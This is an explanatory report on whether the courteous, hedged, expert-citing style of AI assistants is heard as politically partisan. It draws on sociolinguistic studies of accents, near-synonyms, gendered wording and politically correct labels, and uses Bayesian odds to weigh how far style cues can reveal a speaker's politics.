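# Whether a polite, measured assistant voice is perceived as politically coded

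## What it means for a way of speaking to be politically coded

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer most questions in a courteous, even tone, qualify their claims carefully and tend to cite experts. This report calls that default style the assistant voice. A style is politically coded when audiences infer a political side from the style rather than from the content. If the assistant voice is politically coded, some users will see an assistant as partisan even when its developers have balanced the content of its answers. Most of the research comes from the United States, where the sides are usually Democrats and Republicans, and its findings may not hold in countries with other parties and other habits of speech.

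### The assistant voice and the charge against it

Suppose that a user asks whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage and receives this answer, an invented example:

> That's a fair question, and thoughtful people disagree about it. Research suggests that a moderate increase would raise pay for many low-wage workers, while a large one may put some of them out of work. The Congressional Budget Office, for example, has projected both effects. There are reasonable arguments on each side, and much depends on how one weighs higher pay against the risk of fewer jobs.

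| Feature | Where it appears | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | "a fair question"; "thoughtful people disagree" | Shows respect to the user and to both camps |
| Even tone | Throughout: no alarm, sarcasm or blame | Keeps the temperature the same for good and bad news |
| Hedges | "suggests"; "may" | Weaken the commitment to a claim |
| Expert citation | "Research"; the Congressional Budget Office | Rests the claim on someone else's authority |
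| Impersonal phrasing | "There are reasonable arguments"; "how one weighs" | Keeps any "I" out of the answer |

Some critics hear a political side in the polite, measured assistant voice, even when the text names no party and an economist of either party could have written it. Tjón (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Left-Leaning?*, writes that AI systems sound like "progressive-liberal technocrats". Tjón does not think that the models hold opinions, and describes their manner as a "safety grammar", a set of habits that developers instil through alignment training, legal caution and worry about publicity. Tjón still calls the result ideological, because rules about harm determine which arguments get a warning, and fears a model that is polite, overly careful and quietly contemptuous of conservative concerns. Much of this criticism is about content, however. Tjón cites the language of inclusion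 and minority protection as evidence, but that language involves a choice of values as well as a tone, and the essay has no test to separate the two.

Levin (2023), in *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"*, drew the opposite conclusion from similar behaviour. Levin found that the ChatGPT of that year hedged "almost to a fault" and presented both sides of almost any controversy. It showed a mild preference for Democratic positions mainly when users forced it to pick a side. OpenAI has long since replaced that model, but the disagreement over how to interpret careful, two-sided phrasing remains. Levin treats it as evidence of even-handedness, while Tjón hears it as the speech of one camp.

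A complaint from the right can also assume that the manner is *not* coded. Jozef Filko, an IT consultant, argues in The European Conservative's *Who Would AI Vote For?* that a calm, authoritative tone creates an impression of balance while the content leans left. The tone can have that effect only if readers hear it as neutral. Filko and Tjón both worry about progressive influence, but they cannot both be right about how the same reader hears the voice.

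Tests of chatbots' political leanings mostly concern content, so they do not settle whether a way of speaking is politically coded. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis that examined whether chatbots gave balanced responses on controversial subjects and found that ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments. Readers' ratings of whole AI answers have a related limit, because readers see the wording and content together.

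### How a feature of speech acquires a social meaning

Linguists have studied how ways of speaking become associated with social groups for decades, mostly by looking at accents. They use the term "register" for a way of speaking that belongs to a kind of situation or speaker, such as legal, casual or professional speech. A feature of speech "indexes" a social group or quality when it signals that group or quality because listeners associate the two.

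The linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein described how such associations build on one another in what he called orders of indexicality. */aw/ Goes Dahntahn* (Johnstone, 2007) illustrates these orders with a vowel. Some people in southwestern Pennsylvania, especially working-class men, pronounce "downtown" roughly as "dahntahn". At the first order, this is only a correlation that an outsider could measure, and it had no meaning for people whose neighbours all talked the same way. At the second order, people notice the correlation and act on it. Once Pittsburghers became more mobile, some began to hear the vowel as working-class or incorrect, and those who could vary it used it less when they wanted to sound educated. A third order developed from the 1960s, as residents began to discuss "Pittsburghese" openly as a local dialect. The vowel came to stand for the city, and examples of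 the dialect appeared on mugs and T-shirts.

An older meaning remains when a newer one arrives, and different listeners may be at different orders at the same time. Esther R., a Pittsburgher born in 1917, used the local vowel every time it could occur in her interview with Johnstone, could not hear the difference between the two pronunciations of "house", and did not think the city had an accent. Jason E., born in 1987, identified the local version, performed it for the interviewer and called it ugly.

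The scheme suggests that listeners could link the assistant voice to a party through a quality such as being educated. Educated professionals may hedge and cite sources more than other people do, and listeners who notice this come to hear hedging as "educated" or "careful". In a country where graduates lean towards one party, some listeners may then hear "educated" as "Democrat". Each step is an empirical question, and an audience can stop at any of them. Silverstein's *The dialectics of indexical semiosis* argues that talk about social life affects what signs index. If so, essays saying that AI sounds liberal could help create the association they describe.

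A feature of speech rarely has one fixed meaning. The linguist Penelope Eckert calls the range of related meanings a feature can evoke its "indexical field", and listeners choose among those meanings according to the speaker and the setting. A hedge might suggest honesty, timidity, academic training or evasion. Eckert (2012) holds that the meanings of such features are imprecise on their own and become more specific only within a whole style. The same "may" will strike people differently in a scientist's briefing and in a politician's denial.

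A tone can also evoke associations other than party. *HumT DumT* (2025), a study of human-like language in AI output, reports that a human-like tone was associated with warmth and social closeness, and also with femininity and low social status. Low status fits poorly with the image of a technocrat. Friendliness and expert citation may well give listeners different impressions, so "the assistant voice" need not have one social meaning even for one listener.

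How a voice is perceived also depends on the listener. Wade (2025), in *In-Group/Out-Group Dynamics, Contrast, and the Listening Subject in Sociolinguistic Perception*, argues that listeners confer social meaning on speech rather than simply detecting it. Wade and colleagues asked people to judge how accented various American voices were and how likely each speaker was to come from Kansas. Kansans picked the voices they heard as least accented as the likely Kansans, while people from elsewhere picked the most Southern-sounding ones. Kansans also described their own speech mainly by what it was not, which illustrates Wade's broader point that people recognise a "neutral" voice only by contrast with voices they regard as marked. A reader who finds the assistant voice neutral may therefore be reporting how closely it resembles the speech of people they know.

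### Use, inference and reception

Arguments about political style often run together three questions, which need different evidence.

*Use* concerns whether members of one political group use a style more often than members of another. Levin, for example, proposes that the far right online favours taboo-breaking language and slurs, while the far left is more guarded. Researchers can check such claims by counting words in what people write. A difference in use may go unnoticed by everyone except the researcher, as the Pittsburgh vowel once did.

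*Inference* concerns whether audiences guess from the style alone, with the content held fixed, that the speaker belongs to one side. They may do so even when the sides do not differ in their use of the style. Wade cites a study in which listeners without military experience, who knew less about the group, tended to rely on a stereotype linking Southern accents with military identity, whereas listeners who had served did not.

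*Reception* is how much people like and trust a style. Republicans and Democrats may respond differently to a style without either group associating it with a party. In the 2026 forum post *5.5 Instant made me leave ChatGPT*, an anonymous user complained of a "corporate" tone, extreme hedging and forced kindness. The opening of the complaint is about being patronised, not about politics. If such irritation were more common in one party, reception would differ by party, but this would not show that anyone associated the tone with a party.

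Only inference is political coding in the strict sense, but the other two are relevant to it. A real difference in use gives listeners something to learn from, and listeners who hear the other side's voice may like the speaker less. But dislike has many causes, so it does not show that listeners have guessed the speaker's side.

Much of the commentary on AI and expertise is about how people receive expert speech. The philosopher Dan Williams argued in March 2026 that language models produce text skewed towards expert opinion and expert styles of communication. According to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, Williams thinks that models can persuade where human experts fail, because they answer without tiring and "without such status threats", meaning the condescension that people often feel when an expert corrects them. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes a similar argument by John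 Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, who suggests that chatbots, like radio and television, favour elites and experts. Tjón's essay takes the opposite view of courtesy: "Contempt hides remarkably well behind impeccable manners." An experiment could test whether politeness removes the condescension from expert speech or only hides it, and the answer could differ between audiences. Neither result would show that people perceive the polite expert as a Democrat.

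### How much a style can tell a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives inference a precise form. With odds in place of probabilities, it reads:

**P(Democrat | style) / P(Republican | style) = [P(Democrat) / P(Republican)] × [P(style | Democrat) / P(style | Republican)]**

The left-hand side is the listener's odds that the speaker is a Democrat after hearing the style. It equals the listener's odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the style is among Democrats than among Republicans.

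If, hypothetically, 30% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used a style, the likelihood ratio would be 30/20, or 1.5. Hearing the style should move a listener from even odds to 1.5 to 1, a 60% probability that the speaker is a Democrat. That is a real shift, but a listener who guessed "Democrat" every time they heard the style would still be wrong 40% of the time.

Several weak cues together can be strong evidence. Three independent cues of the same strength multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375, which raises the probability to 77%. The cues are independent if, within each party, people who hedge are no more likely than others to be courteous or to cite experts. This is doubtful for the assistant voice, whose features tend to occur together in professional speech. If the three cues always occurred together, hearing all of them would raise the probability only to 60%, the same as hearing one.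 Multiplying could also underestimate the probability, because Eckert's work suggests that a combination of cues may have a meaning that none of them has alone.

The content of an answer can easily outweigh these style cues. Suppose the speaker also states a position that is nine times as common among Republicans as among Democrats. With one style cue, the odds that the speaker is a Democrat become 1.5/9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of 14%. With all three independent style cues, the probability is still only 27%. Style should therefore matter most when an answer takes no position, as in the minimum-wage example.

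Listeners apply the rates they believe in, which may be wrong. Someone who thought that 40% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans used the style would work with a ratio of 4 and, starting from even odds, put the chance that the speaker is a Democrat at 80%. Listeners also start from different odds. A person who already puts the odds at 2 to 1 that an AI company leans left will reach 3 to 1, or 75%, after hearing a single cue of strength 1.5. The same cue would also multiply the odds by 1.5 for a listener who started at even. A high final guess is therefore weak evidence of coding unless one knows what the guess would have been with a different style.

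An AI assistant belongs to no party, so a listener can only guess at the slant of its text or the politics of the people behind it. A listener who knows that companies give nearly all assistants a polite, measured manner has good reason to discount it as a political signal, much as one discounts the courtesy of a bank's form letter. Listeners may not do this in practice.

### Why content is hard to hold constant

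To isolate the effect of style, an experimenter needs two texts that say the same thing in different ways. A blunter version of the minimum-wage answer might read: "A modest raise puts more money in workers' pockets. Push it too high and some of them lose their jobs." This changes the claim as well as the tone. Without "suggests" and "may", the speaker asserts job losses that the original only allowed for, and a supporter of a large increase could object to the substance. The blunter version also omits the fact that the Congressional Budget Office has studied the question.

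An even tone can also remove information. A writer for the Columbia Journalism Review compared footage of the meeting at which JD Vance upbraided the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, with ChatGPT's response on the subject. ChatGPT listed the components of Donald Trump's peace plan in bullet points and never mentioned that the men had raised their voices. The writer thought such noncommittal language amounted to lying by omission. The anger was part of the event, so a text that conveyed it would have been more accurate, though less even in tone.

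Courtesy is the easiest feature to vary by itself, because adding or removing a phrase such as "That's a fair question" has little effect on the claim that follows. Hedges and citations are much harder to separate from the claim. If Democrats and Republicans judge a hedged answer differently, they may be reacting to its manner, or they may disagree about how certain the claim should be.

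## Guessing politics from accent and word choice

Researchers have tested whether Americans infer a speaker's politics from accent by having an actor record the same sentences in two accents, so that only the sound differs. Experiments on word choice are more relevant to written AI answers, but their results are harder to interpret because two words rarely mean exactly the same thing.

### The same sentences in different accents

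In *Judgement of political statements are influenced by speaker identity*, Bi, Marti and colleagues (2021) at the University of California, Berkeley, asked American participants to judge how liberal or conservative spoken statements were. Participants heard the statements in a generic American, Southern American or Australian accent. They tended to judge the same statement as more conservative in the Southern accent, and more liberal in the Australian accent, than in the generic one.

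Participants judged the statements, not the speakers, so the accent affected the slant they heard in the words. The complaint about AI assistants is similar because it also concerns the slant of a text. The Australian result is relevant too, because most Australians do not vote in American elections or belong to either American party. Listeners may have drawn on an idea of Australia or of foreigners in general. Either way, they placed an outsider's voice on the American political scale, and users might do the same with a machine.

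Other experiments have tested the Southern accent on invented political candidates. Karyn Amira and three colleagues had one man and one woman record the same one-minute campaign speech with and without the accent, and 757 people in Alabama and Connecticut each heard one version. Dolan (2018) reported in *Candidates with a Southern accent are viewed more negatively* that listeners assumed the candidate with the accent was more conservative. They also rated that candidate as less honest, intelligent and competent, and were less willing to vote for him or her. Southerners shared this negative view. The accent changed listeners' guesses about the candidate's politics even though the speech mentioned some positions on issues.

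Ash, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Southern Accents and Partisan Stereotypes*, varied both the candidate's accent and the candidate's position. Democrats and Republicans alike were more likely to think a candidate was a Republican if the candidate had a Southern accent, whether the position was typically Democratic or typically Republican. Position may still have mattered more than accent. Under Bayes' rule, an independent cue multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever else the listener knows, so a Southern accent should make a candidate with Democratic positions seem somewhat more Republican, even if most listeners still conclude that the candidate is a Democrat.

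The same experiment measured listeners' guesses about the speaker's politics separately from their opinions of the speaker. Republicans tended to guess that the Southern speaker belonged to their own party, yet they too judged the speaker more negatively and were less willing to vote for him or her, though Democrats were even harsher. Measuring only how much people liked the voice would have shown that both parties disliked it, but would have revealed little about the political guess both were making.

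The guess that someone with a Southern accent is conservative has some basis in fact. *The Southern Voice* (Husser, Eaves and Fernandez, 2019) used telephone surveys in North Carolina in which student interviewers noted how Southern each respondent sounded. Among white respondents, a stronger accent went with more conservative views, with a correlation of 0.22. Hearing conservative answers might have led interviewers to imagine a stronger accent, so a supervisor also rated some respondents after hearing only the introductory script. Those ratings had a slightly higher correlation with ideology, 0.26. Accent therefore accounts for only about 5 to 7% of the variation in ideology, and a listener who treats it as a reliable sign will often be wrong. It would be especially misleading for Black Southerners, many of whom have the accent and most of whom support Democrats.

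### How members of Congress pronounce "Iraq"

A pronunciation can differ between the parties even if no one has shown that listeners use it to guess a speaker's politics. In February 2007 the House of Representatives spent three days debating President George W. Bush's plan to send more troops to Iraq. Hall-Lew, Coppock and Starr (2010), in *Indexing Political Persuasion*, studied the 259 members who said "Iraq" at least three times in recordings of the debate. They noted whether each member usually pronounced the second syllable like "rack" or more like "rock". Of these members, 85% used the same vowel every time.

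After controls for region, Southern accent, gender, age and ethnicity, the odds of saying "rack" rather than "rock" were about twice as high for Republicans as for Democrats (model coefficient 0.695, p = .03). A listener who hears "rack" should therefore put the odds that the member is a Republican about twice as high as a listener who hears "rock". Southern accent did not predict the vowel, so the party difference was not simply a regional one.

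The likely reason is what the vowel suggests about the speaker. Earlier research found that Americans regard the "ah" sound in foreign words as more correct and educated, and Hall-Lew and colleagues argue that it can also convey respect for foreign languages and their speakers. They quote a blog commenter who accused Dick Cheney, then vice president, of stressing "RACK" as a deliberate mispronunciation. Careful phrasing in an AI answer could take on political meaning in the same way, through its association with education. But the commenter already knew Cheney's politics, and the study is evidence only of how people use the vowel, since the researchers did not ask anyone to guess a stranger's party from it.

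### One feature, several meanings

An actor who switches accents may also change pace or warmth without meaning to. Campbell-Kibler (2008), in *I'll be the judge of that*, reduced this risk by editing recordings of eight university students in conversation. Each clip had two versions that were almost identical except for word endings, as in "planning" and "plannin'". In interviews, 55 people discussed the clips, and another 124 then rated the speakers online.

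In two of her clips, a speaker the study calls Elizabeth talked about other people (workers left out of a decision and families rushing around a theme park). When these clips had "-in" endings, 30.0% of listeners described her as compassionate, compared with 7.4% when they had "-ing" endings. But 17.5% of those who heard the "-in" versions called her condescending, and no one who heard the "-ing" versions did. Only one listener chose both descriptions.

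The more formal ending also divided listeners. When a speaker called Valerie used "-ing", 42.4% thought she was trying to impress, compared with 19.0% when she used "-in". Among those who heard "-ing", listeners who found her annoying rated her intelligence at 2.36 on average, while the others rated it at 3.53.

Campbell-Kibler concludes that listeners often recognise the same quality in a performance, such as intelligence, but disagree about whether the speaker has it or is trying to sound that way. Gender, race and regional background did not explain these differences, and Campbell-Kibler did not ask about politics. Still, readers could disagree in the same way about an assistant's "That's a fair question", which some may take as respect and others as a display of respect. Tjón's suspicion that good manners can conceal contempt is an example of the second reaction. An average rating could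 hide this disagreement because the two reactions would partly cancel out.

### Guessing a party from near-synonyms

Written text has no accent, but it does have word choice. Sloman, Oppenheimer and DeDeo (2021), in *Can we detect conditioned variation in political speech?*, tested whether people can tell which party favours a word, even when the other party has a word for the same thing. They began with speeches in the House of Representatives from 2012 to 2017, which gave them about 13.5 million words after they removed some common words and names. For each word *w*, they calculated:

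**log odds = log₂ [P(w | Republican) / P(w | Democrat)]**

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, with Republicans in the numerator. Its logarithm is positive for words Republicans use more, such as "monetary", and negative for words Democrats use more, such as "financial".

The researchers then ran four studies with American participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The standardised effect in the table is the difference in answers between the Republican and Democratic conditions, relative to the spread of individual answers. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

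| Study | Participants analysed | What they judged | Correct answers | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 147 | 75 words typical of one party | 58.6% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 96 | 87 pairs of words that a computer had matched for meaning | 52.0% | 0.09 |
| 3a | 174 | Single words from 25 pairs of hand-picked synonyms | 53% | 0.16 |
| 3b | 170 | Lists of five words from Study 3a | 57.2% | 0.30 |

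Study 1 did not control for meaning, so participants could have guessed from the subject that a word brought to mind. In Study 2, the computer matched words that occur in similar contexts, which also produced pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". The overall score was not clearly better than chance. The pair "illegal" and "undocumented", two rival political labels, was among those that participants got right most often.

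Study 3a was the cleanest test of style. It used 25 pairs of words, such as "discussion" and "conversation", or "kinds" and "types". The researchers chose only words that leaned towards the same party in the House and in presidential debates, as just 59% of the words found in both settings did. Participants saw one word from each pair and rated it on a six-point scale from almost certainly a Democrat to almost certainly a Republican. The ratings differed significantly in the right direction for eight pairs and in the wrong direction for three. One of the eight was "barriers" and "walls", which participants may have recognised because of Donald Trump's slogan "build the wall".

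Participants in these studies had to identify which way a word leans. Identifying a real speaker's party is harder, because members of both parties use most of these words. The words in Study 3a had average log odds of about 0.4 in either direction, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Starting from even odds, a listener who heard one of these near-synonyms and knew the leaning of every word would be right about the speaker's party only 57% of the time. A listener who knew the leaning only 53% of the time, like the participants, would be right 50.4% of the time, which is barely better than chance.

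Participants could infer more from several words together than from one. In Study 3b, each list contained words from one party only, and the standardised effect was nearly twice as large as for single words. Ordinary prose mixes words that lean towards each party, so the cues in an AI answer would often cancel out.

In Study 3b, participants correctly identified 64.7% of the Republican lists but only 49.8% of the Democratic ones. Study 3a had a smaller difference in the same direction. Daniel Oppenheimer, one of the researchers, suggested two possible reasons (Kish, 2021, *The Politics of Synonyms*). Republicans had recently controlled the White House and Congress, so people may have heard more of their language. Most participants were also liberal, and a party's way of speaking may be easier for outsiders to notice. Study 2 complicates both explanations, because its participants were better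 at picking out the Democratic word (53.7%) than the Republican one (50.4%).

A general tendency to answer "Republican" could also explain much of the difference in Study 3b. Participants gave that answer for 64.7% of the Republican lists and 50.2% of the Democratic lists. The gap of 14.5 percentage points shows that they could tell the two kinds apart somewhat. But if they had given each answer equally often overall, with the same gap, they would have identified about 57% of each kind correctly. Lists of politically neutral words would have shown how often people answer "Republican" when the wording offers no clue.

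### How a description can suggest loyalty

Readers can also infer a speaker's political side from how the speaker describes other people. The psychologist Shanette Porter and two colleagues asked participants to imagine hearing about a man named Peter, and implied to half that he was a Democrat and to the other half that he was a Republican. Participants then read an unknown speaker's account of Peter helping someone in a wheelchair and being rude.

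The Association for Psychological Science's *We Infer a Speaker's Social Identity from Subtle Linguistic Cues* describes two versions of a speaker's account of Peter, who did a good deed and was also rude. One version presented the good deed as a character trait ("Peter is helpful") and the rudeness as a single event. The other presented the good deed as an action ("Peter pushes the wheelchair up the ramp") and the rudeness as a trait. Readers of the first version were more likely to think that the speaker and Peter belonged to the same group. This held whether Peter seemed to be a Democrat or a Republican. Readers' own affiliations had no detectable effect on the guess, although they may have influenced how much readers liked the speaker.

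The political clue was thus the combination of generous generalisations about someone's good behaviour and narrow descriptions of their bad behaviour. Abstract language alone was neither Democratic nor Republican. An AI answer could give a similar impression by calling one president compassionate and reporting only that another signed a bill to help the poor. Both sentences might be polite and accurate, and a reader would see the difference only by comparing them. The difference is partly in content as well as style, because calling Peter "helpful" is a broader claim than reporting one thing he did.

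These participants were reading text, and in further tests they used the cues to categorise speakers even when the researchers had not asked them to. The work is therefore more relevant to AI answers than experiments that make every participant choose a party. But the researchers had told participants that someone was communicating with them, and readers may be less inclined to look for political loyalties in text they know comes from a machine.

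### Masculine and feminine wording

The closest thing in this research to a warm, courteous voice is language that people regard as feminine. In *Linking Gender, Language, and Partisanship* (Roberts and Utych, 2020), people rated 700 words as masculine or feminine. The more masculine words also tended to seem more dominant and more negative. Republican presidents used more masculine language in their State of the Union addresses than Democratic presidents did, and the Republican Party's platform had more masculine wording than the Democratic one. An attentive listener could therefore have learned a real difference in how the two parties use language.

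*A Delicate Hand or Two-Fisted Aggression?* (Roberts and Utych, 2022) then tested the inference in three experiments. Participants perceived political candidates who used feminine language as more liberal. Liberals tended to prefer those candidates, while conservatives preferred candidates who used masculine language, whatever the candidate's sex. Perceived ideology accounted for most of this difference, which suggests that conservatives liked feminine wording less mainly because it made the candidate sound liberal.

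In the experiments on Southern accents, by contrast, Republicans disliked a voice they associated with their own side. If people respond to an assistant's warmth as they did to feminine wording, inferring its politics could directly make conservatives like it less. But the evidence for that causal order is weaker than the evidence that wording affects perceived ideology. Roberts and Utych varied the wording experimentally but only measured perceived ideology and preference, so people may also have assumed that a candidate they liked shared their views.

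Feminine wording is different from courtesy, since a speaker can use feminine words to insult someone or masculine words to thank them. Word choice can also change the message. A politician who promises a delicate hand proposes something different from one who promises aggression. Masculine words also tended to be more negative, so part of the effect may come from how pleasant the language was. Sloman and colleagues report from separate work that the positive or negative tone of words strongly affects guesses about a speaker's party.

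*HumT DumT* associated a human-like tone in AI output with femininity. If readers who make that association also associate femininity with liberal politics, a friendly assistant could sound slightly liberal to them. But assistants also cite experts and can sound authoritative, which is closer to the dominance that people perceive in masculine words. A study would need to test both associations together to find out whether the voice as a whole seems feminine and, if so, whether that makes it seem liberal.

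### When the audience knows more

Most real political messages include stronger clues than accent or wording, and these can greatly reduce the influence of weaker ones. One set of experiments tested this with photographs of an invented candidate. Without other information, 40.7% of participants thought a male candidate standing in front of a curtain was a Democrat. The figure fell to 13.7% when the curtain was replaced by a scene with guns and to 18.5% when it was replaced by one with a truck. Scenes meant to suggest a Democrat had less effect. The figure was 43.3% with organic food and 48.1% with a Toyota Prius.

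In two national surveys of 1,283 and 1,000 American adults, the researchers then added a short description of the candidate's policy, which was either a cut in business taxes or more spending on job retraining and unemployment benefits. The policy changed the share of participants who thought the candidate was a Democrat by roughly 30 to 50 percentage points. Most backgrounds no longer had a clear effect, even among participants who could remember the picture. Guns still made a candidate with the Democratic policy seem more Republican, but gun control is itself a political issue. In the first survey, a tattoo parlour also made the candidate seem more Republican, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

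An AI answer about taxes contains political content, as the candidate's policy did. If readers treat its tone as these participants treated most of the photographs, its position on taxes will matter far more than its politeness. A recipe or medical advice contains no political position to override the tone, but readers also have less reason to wonder about politics.

Some political guesses are much harder to correct. *People make remarkably stubborn assumptions about others' political beliefs* (Dolan, 2023) describes five experiments that Carsten Sander of the University of Hamburg and Juliane Degner ran with 1,012 participants. Participants read short accounts of what people said or did and readily labelled those people "feminist", "hippie" or "vegan", among other categories. In one account, Michelle decided against coffee after learning that the café had no soy milk. Some participants also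 read that she was lactose intolerant, which weakened their impression that she was vegan but did not remove it.

Three of the experiments tested whether participants made such guesses without being asked to. In two of these, participants had to say whether a word such as "vegan" had appeared in the account. They were slower to say that it had not when the account implied the word, which suggests they had already thought of the category. In the third, participants more often misremembered a label as something they had read when the account implied it. An innocent explanation for the behaviour did not significantly reduce these effects.

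The photographs and the café story involve different kinds of extra information. A candidate's policy is direct evidence of the candidate's party, whereas lactose intolerance only explains why Michelle might want soy milk and leaves open whether she is vegan. Similarly, knowing that companies make nearly all assistants courteous explains an assistant's politeness without ruling out a political leaning. The Hamburg experiments suggest that readers who have already made such an inference may keep it even after learning of another explanation. However, those experiments used behaviour and opinions as clues, and asking for soy milk is much stronger evidence of veganism than a polite phrase is of party.

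### From human speakers to machine text

The accent experiments apply most directly to assistants that speak aloud. If a company gives its assistant a Southern voice, some American listeners will probably hear the same words as more conservative. The results do not show that a generic American voice sounds neutral, because Bi and colleagues used it as the baseline for the other accents, and a listener can hear two voices as liberal but one as more so.

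Husser and colleagues note that people acquire their accents and many of their political attitudes when young, which helps to explain why the two go together. An assistant's manner instead reflects the text it learned from and the choices of the company that trained it, so any sound inference from it would be about that text and those choices. Listeners may judge an assistant as they would a person anyway, since much of this guessing appears to be quick and unprompted.

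Many of the experiments also prompted participants to think about politics. Participants evaluated candidates for office or chose between Democrat and Republican, and the scale Sloman and colleagues used had no option for a speaker who belonged to neither party. A user who asks an assistant to explain a mortgage isn't asked to judge its politics. Even if the way a speaker talks has a sizeable effect on forced guesses, the user may therefore never think about the assistant's politics.

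None of these experiments varied politeness, hedging or expert citation while keeping the rest of the message the same. They show that listeners can infer politics from features with no political content, but not that they do so from the features that define the assistant voice.

Listeners' expectations may matter as much as the speech features themselves. In Campbell-Kibler's interviews, listeners thought "-ing" was natural for Elizabeth, so they noticed "-in" and looked for an explanation. Many users now expect an assistant to be courteous, so if one were blunt, they might look for a reason, including a political one.

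## Polite, blunt and neutral names for the same people and events

A speaker can be polite to the listener but rude about someone else, or the other way around. "Thanks for asking. Illegals pay sales tax like everyone else" is courteous to the listener but harsh about immigrants. "What a stupid question. Undocumented immigrants pay sales tax like everyone else" insults the listener but refers to immigrants respectfully. If Americans hear respectful names such as "undocumented immigrants" as liberal, an assistant could sound liberal because of the names it uses, even if its courtesy toward users had no political meaning.

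### Changing the label in a politician's statement

Rosenblum, Schroeder and Gino (*Tell It Like It Is*, 2020) studied how Americans judge people who use "politically correct" language, which they define as language meant to seem sensitive to others' feelings, especially those of people who seem socially disadvantaged. They ran a pilot survey, six main experiments and three supplementary ones, with a reported total of 4,956 participants. In most of the experiments, participants rated how warm a politician was and how easily influenced. The researchers treated resistance to influence as a form of authenticity, so a merely stubborn politician would also have scored as authentic.

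In the pilot survey of 201 people, liberals reported speaking in a politically correct way more often than conservatives did (3.59 against 2.99 on a five-point scale), which suggests a real difference in use. Conservatives were more likely to define speaking this way as censoring oneself (36.0% against 19.8% of liberals), while liberals were more likely to define it as considering other people's feelings (23.8% against 5.3% of conservatives).

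The first experiment changed the politician's opinions along with the labels, so the second used a more controlled text. Its 305 participants read a senator's call for a national conversation about immigrants, gay and transgender people, or people with learning disabilities. Senators who used the more respectful label, such as "undocumented immigrants", scored 4.31 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 3.60 for those who used a label such as "illegal immigrants". But they seemed easier to influence (4.46 compared with 3.77). Participants rated both groups of senators as equally competent.

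This difference in perceived influence was larger among conservatives. The researchers had also expected the difference in warmth to be larger among liberals, but the test for that was not statistically significant. The two texts differed in how the senator introduced the label, as well as in the label itself. One senator said "I think the appropriate term for them is", and the other said "I think we all know that I'm talking about". Some listeners may have disliked being told which term was appropriate, whatever the term was.

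A supplementary experiment with 430 participants added a group who read a politician's biography but heard no statement. Participants rated politicians who used respectful language about as easy to influence as those they had not heard (4.02 against 4.17, not a significant difference). They rated those who used harsh language as harder to influence (3.53). Harsh names therefore made these politicians, all of them Republicans, seem more authentic than usual, but respectful names did not make them seem less authentic.

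In the fifth experiment, ordinary people wrote down their true opinions in both a politically correct and a politically incorrect way. Another 358 participants read these texts as statements by senators. They found the politically correct versions more strategic, which best explained why they thought the senators who supposedly made them were easier to influence. Yet the writers, both liberal and conservative, had felt more authentic when writing the politically correct version (5.54 against 4.53 out of 7). People can evidently mistake sincere consideration for calculation. They would have better reason to suspect calculation in an assistant, because its developers chose its manner deliberately.

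### When conservatives sympathise with the group

Most of these labels were for groups that liberals tend to favour. In the fourth experiment, 801 participants read the same call for a national conversation about one of six groups. A pretest had shown that liberals sympathised most with undocumented immigrants, LGBTQ people and supporters of abortion rights, and conservatives with religious Christians, poor white people and opponents of abortion. The harsh labels included "illegals" for immigrants, "white trash" for poor white people and "Bible thumpers" for Christians.

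| Groups named | Participants | Speaker's warmth: respectful / harsh label | Ease of influence: respectful / harsh label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured by liberals | Liberals | 4.44 / 3.22 | 4.38 / 3.68 |
| Favoured by liberals | Conservatives | 4.80 / 3.56 | 4.43 / 3.52 |
| Favoured by conservatives | Liberals | 4.05 / 3.48 | 4.09 / 3.15 |
| Favoured by conservatives | Conservatives | 4.17 / 2.96 | 3.89 / 3.73 |

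When a speaker insulted a group that conservatives favoured, conservatives lowered their rating of the speaker's warmth by 1.21 points and liberals by only 0.57. Liberals also thought this speaker was clearly harder to influence, while conservatives saw little difference. Rosenblum and colleagues describe this as a reversal of the usual pattern, in which conservatives respond to the authenticity of harsh language and liberals to its coldness.

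Groups that liberals favoured were an exception to that pattern. On average, conservatives marked the speaker down for harsh labels as much as liberals did (1.24 and 1.22 points). Only people with strong views reacted differently. Very liberal participants saw a large difference in warmth between the two kinds of speaker, while very conservative ones saw no clear difference. The researchers' Behavioral Scientist article, *Reactions to Political Correctness Are Not Inherently Partisan*, likewise reports that moderates on both sides largely agreed.

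Another supplementary experiment tested names for a group that liberals and conservatives viewed similarly. Its 402 participants read about either "obese individuals" or "fatties". The speaker who used the respectful term again seemed warmer and easier to influence, but liberals and conservatives did not differ clearly on influence and differed only slightly on warmth. Respectful naming affects a speaker's image even when neither side is especially attached to the group. Political disagreement over respectful naming seems to depend largely on which group the speaker is naming.

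A conservative user may not object to considerate language itself, but may object to an assistant that calls one side of the abortion debate "pro-choice" and the other "anti-choice". Developers could miss the problem if the two labels appear in separate answers, because each answer might look polite on its own.

### What listeners guessed about the speaker's politics

Ratings of warmth and authenticity measure how people receive a speaker, but three of the experiments also give some evidence of what people infer about the speaker's views. In one, 302 students and other people at a West Coast university, 87% of them liberal, watched a short video of a real Republican politician. Those who saw a politically correct clip expected the politician to support affirmative action and transgender rights more than the other viewers did (2.37 against 1.47 on a five-point scale). The standardised effect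 was about 1.2, several times larger than any in Sloman and colleagues' word-choice experiments. But the clips differed in content. In one, Jeb Bush supported birthright citizenship, and in the other he called for stricter enforcement to prevent "anchor babies".

The experiment with six groups kept the rest of the statement the same, and its effects were much smaller. Participants thought that a speaker who used harsh labels was less likely to support affirmative action and more likely to support the death penalty. The published statistics imply standardised effects of roughly 0.3 and 0.2. The statement mentioned neither policy, so participants inferred something about the speaker's wider politics from the label.

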